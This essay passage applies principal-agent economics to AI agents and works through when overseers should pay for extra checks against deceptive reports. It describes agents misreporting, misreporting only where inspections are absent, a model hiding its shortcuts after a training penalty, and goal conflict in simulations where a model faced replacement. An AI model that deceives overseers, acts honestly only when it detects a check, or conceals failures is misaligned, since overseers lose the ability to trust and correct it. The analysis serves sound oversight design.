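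The best argument for using contractors as evidence about AI agents is that a contractor's buyer is in a similar position to someone who delegates to an agent. Both know less about the work than whoever is doing it, and both often have to reward what looks like success. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' theory of delegation applies both to people who delegate to AI agents and to AI agents that supervise others. A supervisor may not see everything an agent has read, can't easily interpret its internal computation and may not see its reasoning. Rauba and colleagues accept that this is harmless when the agent reports truthfully and shares the supervisor's goals. Their evidence that goals can conflict comes partly from simulations in which a model faced replacement. They make a good case that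 an agent could get away with a false report, but a weaker case that agents often have a reason to make one.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, compares networks of AI agents to the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. He describes agents' confident wrong answers as "faithful reports of mistaken beliefs", but notes that the companies offering the agents have an incentive to overstate the agents' abilities. A company may therefore exaggerate what a sincere agent can do, just as managers can deliberately cut a bid based on an estimator's sincere figures. Mittal's argument is theoretical, and he did not measure how common honest mistakes or deliberate overstatements are.

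In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used the comparison to argue for less alarm. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that automated systems might fail together in a way people could not recover from. Hanson said this fear did not fit the large literature on how human agents fail their employers. His objection is mainly about the size of the loss, and an agent can lie without causing a catastrophe. Economists' models of delegation also usually assume that the employer knows what the agent could do and can enforce the agreement, which may not be true of a very capable AI system.

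The case against the comparison is that contractors' errors reflect profit, careers and human psychology, such as a manager's hope of promotion or a reluctance to take pessimistic scenarios seriously. An AI agent has no career to protect, but it may have learned optimism from human writing, and a grader's reward may affect it much as a fee affects a contractor. Researchers have to test both possibilities on agents, because Boeing's losses can't show whether either is true.

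Even if agents behaved exactly like contractors, the contractor record would not tell an overseer how often to expect deception, because nobody knows what share of contractors' overruns was deliberate. Users' complaints about agents are more direct evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted a sample of these complaints and found that 3.6 percent concerned agents that expressed too much certainty and 0.5 percent concerned agents that rated their own work too highly. It put deceptive optimisation in a separate category. But users can't complain about a deception they haven't noticed, and they may describe an honest mistake as a lie.

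### When is a small chance of deceit worth a check?

An overseer can guard against deception without knowing exactly how common it is. An extra check is worth making if

probability of deceit × added loss > cost of the check.

The added loss is the harm from a deceptive report that her ordinary checks would miss. Suppose the probability of deceit is 2 percent, the added loss is 500 and the extra check costs 5. If the check always works, it avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is worth making even though 98 percent of reports involve no deceit. It would not be worth making if the probability fell below 1 percent.

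The added loss can be large because a deceptive agent may misreport only where she doesn't look. If she samples reports at random, she will find honest mistakes about as often as they occur. But an agent that reports accurately whenever it detects a check can pass every inspection, even if all its other reports are false.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers an AI provider that might secretly use a cheaper model than the buyer wants. If an affordable inspection reveals which model the provider chose, the buyer can use it to ensure that the provider gains nothing from the substitution.

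AI reviewers can also make checks cheap. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewer told to look for bugs cost 52 cents per repair, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary reviewer. If each bad repair that gets through costs $500, the extra 29 cents pays for itself by preventing one such loss in about 1,700 repairs. This holds whether the bad repair came with a lie or an honest mistake. Adding more reviewers helps much less if they share a blind spot. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

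Real checks also miss some deception and raise false alarms. Suppose the check that costs 5 per report catches 80 percent of deceptive reports but also flags 10 percent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it will flag 16 of the 20 deceptive ones and 98 of the 980 honest ones. Checking them all costs 5,000 and avoids a loss of 8,000. If the overseer has someone redo the flagged work at 10 per report, she spends another 1,140 and is still 1,860 better off. But if she treats all 114 flags as suspected lies and spends 50 investigating each one, her total cost rises to 10,700, which is more than the loss she avoids, so she would be better off without the check.

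Treating honest errors as lies may also teach agents to hide them. If developers penalise every report that a check flags, training will favour whatever avoids a flag, which could be better work or silence about failures. Google's accidental penalty, for example, led a model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Developers who want agents to admit failures should make sure an agent loses less reward by reporting a failure than by leaving it for a check to find.
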